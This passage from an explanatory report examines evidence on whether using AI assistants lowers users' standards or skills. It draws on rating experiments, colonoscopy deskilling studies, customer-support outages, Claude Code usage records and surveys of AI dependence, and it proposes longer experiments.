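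Higher expectations raised people's ratings in this experiment but seem to have lowered them in Arena. For both results to hold, $\alpha$ in the formula above would have to outweigh $\delta$ in one case and not in the other. This is plausible because the two kinds of expectation differ. The page told people what to expect from one particular model, which could make its answers seem cleverer. Arena voters don't know which model they are judging, so their expectations of AI in general can serve only as a standard.

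So a company could raise its approval ratings for a while by describing its assistant more impressively, even if its users' standards stayed the same or rose. Ratings collected under a familiar brand are therefore poor evidence about standards. However, the experiment took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Frequent users of an assistant may also be happier with it. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) asked 450 online workers to discuss a decision with ChatGPT, such as which diet or home insulation to choose. After each reply, people said whether it had exceeded, met or fallen short of their expectations. Frequent ChatGPT users more often said that replies had met or exceeded their expectations. The median participant's average rating was 2.6 among daily users, 2.5 among weekly users and 2.4 among people who used it less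 or had never tried it.

We would see this if using ChatGPT lowered people's standards, but several other explanations are at least as likely. People who find ChatGPT useful use it more. Everyone in the study wrote their own requests, so frequent users may have written better ones and received better replies. They may also have a more accurate idea of what ChatGPT can do, so a reply could meet their expectations without meeting a very high standard. Frequent users also read faster, which could reflect practice or less careful checking. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether any of them had changed.

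When a reply fell short, people tended to write a longer next request with more varied wording. At least within a session, many seem to have responded to disappointment by trying harder rather than settling for less.

Arena voters with more experience were harsher. When comparing the same pair of models in the same month, people who had already cast at least ten votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than people who had cast fewer. Practice at comparing unnamed models may well affect people differently from daily use of one familiar assistant. Regular use of one assistant can also reduce how much people enjoy it, as with the warm, companion-like models whose ratings declined over a month.

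### Showing the same answers months apart

No study has yet shown users of a single assistant the same saved answers at the start and again months later. Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI for similar tasks and then judge the same saved pairs of answers, with a later follow-up. Extending the experiment to six months would test quite directly whether standards fall.

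Researchers could recruit people who rarely use AI and randomly assign them to three groups. One group would get a single assistant whose version stays fixed, another would get a choice of several assistants that improve over time, and the third would get none. At the start, after three months and after six, everyone would judge the same unlabelled answers, some good, some obviously thin and some fluent but wrong. New answers would be mixed in to make the repeated ones harder to remember. For each pair, people would say which answer was better and, separately, whether they would accept either one.

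Pointing out the errors in half of the answers would help show whether people who accepted more weak answers had lower standards or just missed the errors. If people with several assistants became pickier and people with only one didn't, the rise on Arena was probably caused by comparing rival assistants. A fourth group, who had agreed to take part in such an experiment, could use an assistant that slowly got worse, to test whether standards fall when quality falls as well as rise when it rises.

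The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. Suppose the six-month change in the share of weak answers a person accepts has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people. About 140 people per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. The researchers would need to recruit more than that because some people would drop out, and those who had become dissatisfied with their assistant might leave first.

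## Skill and reliance outside the laboratory

Most laboratory tests of unaided skill follow a single practice session, but some doctors and office workers have used AI for months or years. Employers rarely test them without it, so the field evidence comes mainly from days when the tool is switched off or broken. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The AI tool marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination.

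### Polish doctors on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the tool arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

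Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Allowing for chance, the fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The nineteen doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they can't simply have failed to learn the skill.

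This study was not randomised, although some later papers call it that. The clinics took part in a randomised trial that assigned AI by date, but that randomisation only helps to compare days with and without AI after the tool arrived. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a difference between separate groups of patients seen in different months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists general trends over time, a change in patients and the season as other possible explanations.

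The patients differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The later patients were slightly younger and more often men. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

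On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was more than on days without it but less than before the tool arrived, although the drop from the earlier period wasn't statistically significant. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less careful and the tool only partly made up for it. These explanations can't be separated using the study's data.

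Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks it matters that the study didn't report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas. If these doctors hurried on days without AI, they may have become less patient rather than less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. Within three months, that seems more likely than forgetting a skill they had practised for decades.

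In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) repeat another published objection, that the study's secondary outcomes would have fallen significantly if doctors had really lost skill, but didn't. This is less convincing. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same as the 21% relative fall in the detection rate. The fall wasn't statistically significant because the average is a noisier measure. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

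The five women among the nineteen doctors account for much of the result. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, since people who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next. Budzyń and colleagues raise the same possibility for the clinics that started with high detection rates.

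In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who leave part of the search to a tool may put their attention to better use, for example by making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if clinics let the unaided skill disappear, so they want clinics to monitor performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. Replying to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating", which seems right.

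### When the tool goes away for good

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their comparison in advance. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Before the study, seven had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies and six had done more. The main measure was how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger.

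| | Poland | Norway, less experienced | Norway, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| Detection without AI, later | 22.4% | 36.3% | 27.2% |
| Odds of detection without AI, later compared with before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

In the last row, 1 means no change, and the brackets give the range compatible with chance. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but kept no clear benefit after it was removed. Their detection rate looks higher at the end than at the start, mostly because some doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase. Neither group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, a fall of up to about five points is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely.

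Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had the tool on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the tool is gone. The Norwegian study also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a decline limited to those. The experienced Norwegians didn't find more polyps with AI, and may never have relied on it much.

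The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, since every doctor went through the three phases in the same order. For the less experienced doctors, the last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, and improvement from ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), it covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies and found no decline in the doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Again, they could have improved for other reasons over three years, and some of the researchers had developed the tool. The editorial also misdescribes the Polish study, attributing the decline there mainly to less experienced doctors.

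*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about Okumura and colleagues' study, draws a much less reassuring conclusion from the same data. Doctors found large adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the tool distracts doctors with tiny growths. A difference between the two groups of patients seems at least as likely, even though the groups were matched, because it would be surprising if distraction made doctors overlook half of all invasive cancers.

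Even if AI did make some of these doctors worse at colonoscopy, none of the studies tested whether they became easier to satisfy. Like the bookkeeper who can no longer check a formula, a doctor who searches less carefully may be content with a tool that misses a lot.

### What people learn from a tool

Some workers keep what they learned from an AI tool when it stops working. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, many of whom had software that suggested replies during chats. When the software failed without warning, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than before they got it, and the gain was larger for those who had used it longer.

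That is what we would expect if the agents had learned from the suggestions. They read each one and decided whether to use it, so they had a steady supply of examples. The less experienced agents, who had the most to learn, also gained the most from the software. But the researchers measured how quickly agents worked during the outages, which doesn't show how good their replies were. The outages were also too short to show how long the agents would have kept the benefit without the software.

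Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes 2018 research on accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is closer to deskilling in the strict sense than anything in the colonoscopy studies, and it took much longer than three months. A system that does a task automatically also gives people less to learn from than one that shows them a suggestion each time.

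Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots in which automation left the skill of flying by hand mostly intact but did more damage to the ability to keep track of the situation, work out what had gone wrong and decide what to do next. People need much the same abilities to notice a bad answer from an assistant, so testing whether users can still do the work themselves could miss the most important loss. By contrast, Margondai and colleagues also cite reviews of well over a hundred classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills, but they point out that a language model, unlike a calculator, can take over the pupil's reasoning too.

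### Do experienced users check less?

Developers can observe reliance directly because they have records of what users do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

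So experienced users delegated more and also intervened more. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the two figures are partly linked, because users who let the agent run have to interrupt it to stop a bad action, which users who approve each action can simply refuse. The records also don't show how carefully people read the finished code. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

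Delegating more can be sensible if the tool is getting better. Anthropic also found that its employees went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

A simple calculation shows when it makes sense to stop checking. Suppose a check takes $c$ minutes and always finds a mistake, and a mistake that slips through costs $L$ minutes to fix later. If a share $e$ of the tool's answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile only when

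$$eL > c.$$

If a check takes 3 minutes and a missed mistake wastes an hour, the user should check as long as more than 5% of answers are wrong. If a new version reduces the error rate from 10% to 2%, she should stop checking. She would then rely on the tool more and accept a larger share of its mistakes, but her standard would not have changed.

Overreliance can look the same in a developer's records. In a made-up example, a programmer receives 100 suggestions in both her first and twelfth months, but the tool makes half as many mistakes by the twelfth.

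| | Month 1 | Month 12, careful user | Month 12, careless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Suggestions accepted | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Share of wrong suggestions accepted | 40% | 30% | 80% |

The developer sees acceptance rise from 70 to 85 either way. If its training rewarded accepted suggestions, it would reward both outcomes equally. To tell them apart, someone has to find out which suggestions were wrong. The careless user may still have made a reasonable choice if the mistakes are easy to fix, so researchers also need to know how serious the mistakes were and how much time she saved by not checking.

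The best test would give people one fixed version of the tool for several months and plant a few known mistakes in its answers at a constant rate. If the same people caught fewer of these mistakes over time, and lost more from the ones they missed than they saved by checking less, their reliance would have become excessive. Comparing new and experienced users of the same version would be quicker, but it would again mix the effect of experience with differences between people who keep using the tool and those who stop.

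### What people report about themselves

Records of use don't show whether people feel dependent on AI. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 American adults in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. An earlier study had 149 participants, and these 114 were the ones who also completed the last survey.

| | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
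| Dependence on AI (5–20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1–5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

People felt more dependent on AI over the 14 months, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. The rise in dependence was statistically clear but small. Most people still reported very little dependence, with scores near the minimum of 5, and only 41% had a higher score at the end than at the start.

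These people don't seem to have become easier to satisfy in every sense. If they had come to approve of AI more readily, their positive attitudes toward it would probably have risen. They are a little more like the users of the warm model in the month-long trial, who liked it less over time but were sadder to lose it. The comparison is loose because the survey was about AI in general, not the quality of particular answers. The measure of dependence also covers things like losing control over one's use, which is different from accepting answers without checking.

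Between the first two surveys, some participants spent five weeks using an assigned assistant for social and emotional conversations, while the rest used AI as they normally would. A year later, the first group scored 7.06 for dependence and the second 6.58, a difference that could easily be chance. This is weak evidence that a few weeks of heavier use have no lasting effect. But everyone was free to use AI during the following year, and no group went without it. Those who dropped out before the last survey were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition, so the people who remained may have been less at risk.

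Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% (11 of 21 people) in the first survey to 95.7% (22 of 23) in the last. The middle survey had 36 respondents. Some people dropped out and others joined, so the increase partly reflects who answered each survey. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers describe it as an exploratory pilot.

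Participants also attempted four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest, but this compares different problems rather than performance over time, so it doesn't show that anyone lost skill. Participants' confidence is more relevant here. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right, though the study doesn't show that using AI had made people worse at judging their answers.

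Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing their skills by relying too much on AI. These figures help gauge how much support there might be for regular practice without AI. They are very weak evidence of how many have lost any skill, since people can worry about something that hasn't happened to them, especially after reading news stories about it.

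People can also lose a skill, or fail to gain one, without noticing. The Turkish students who copied answers from an assistant thought they had learned as much as their classmates. Suh and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement. Someone who rates her dependence higher than she did a year ago may have become more dependent, or she may have become more aware of a habit she already had. A hospital could check whether doctors who worry about losing skill are right by surveying its doctors and also recording how they perform on days without AI.
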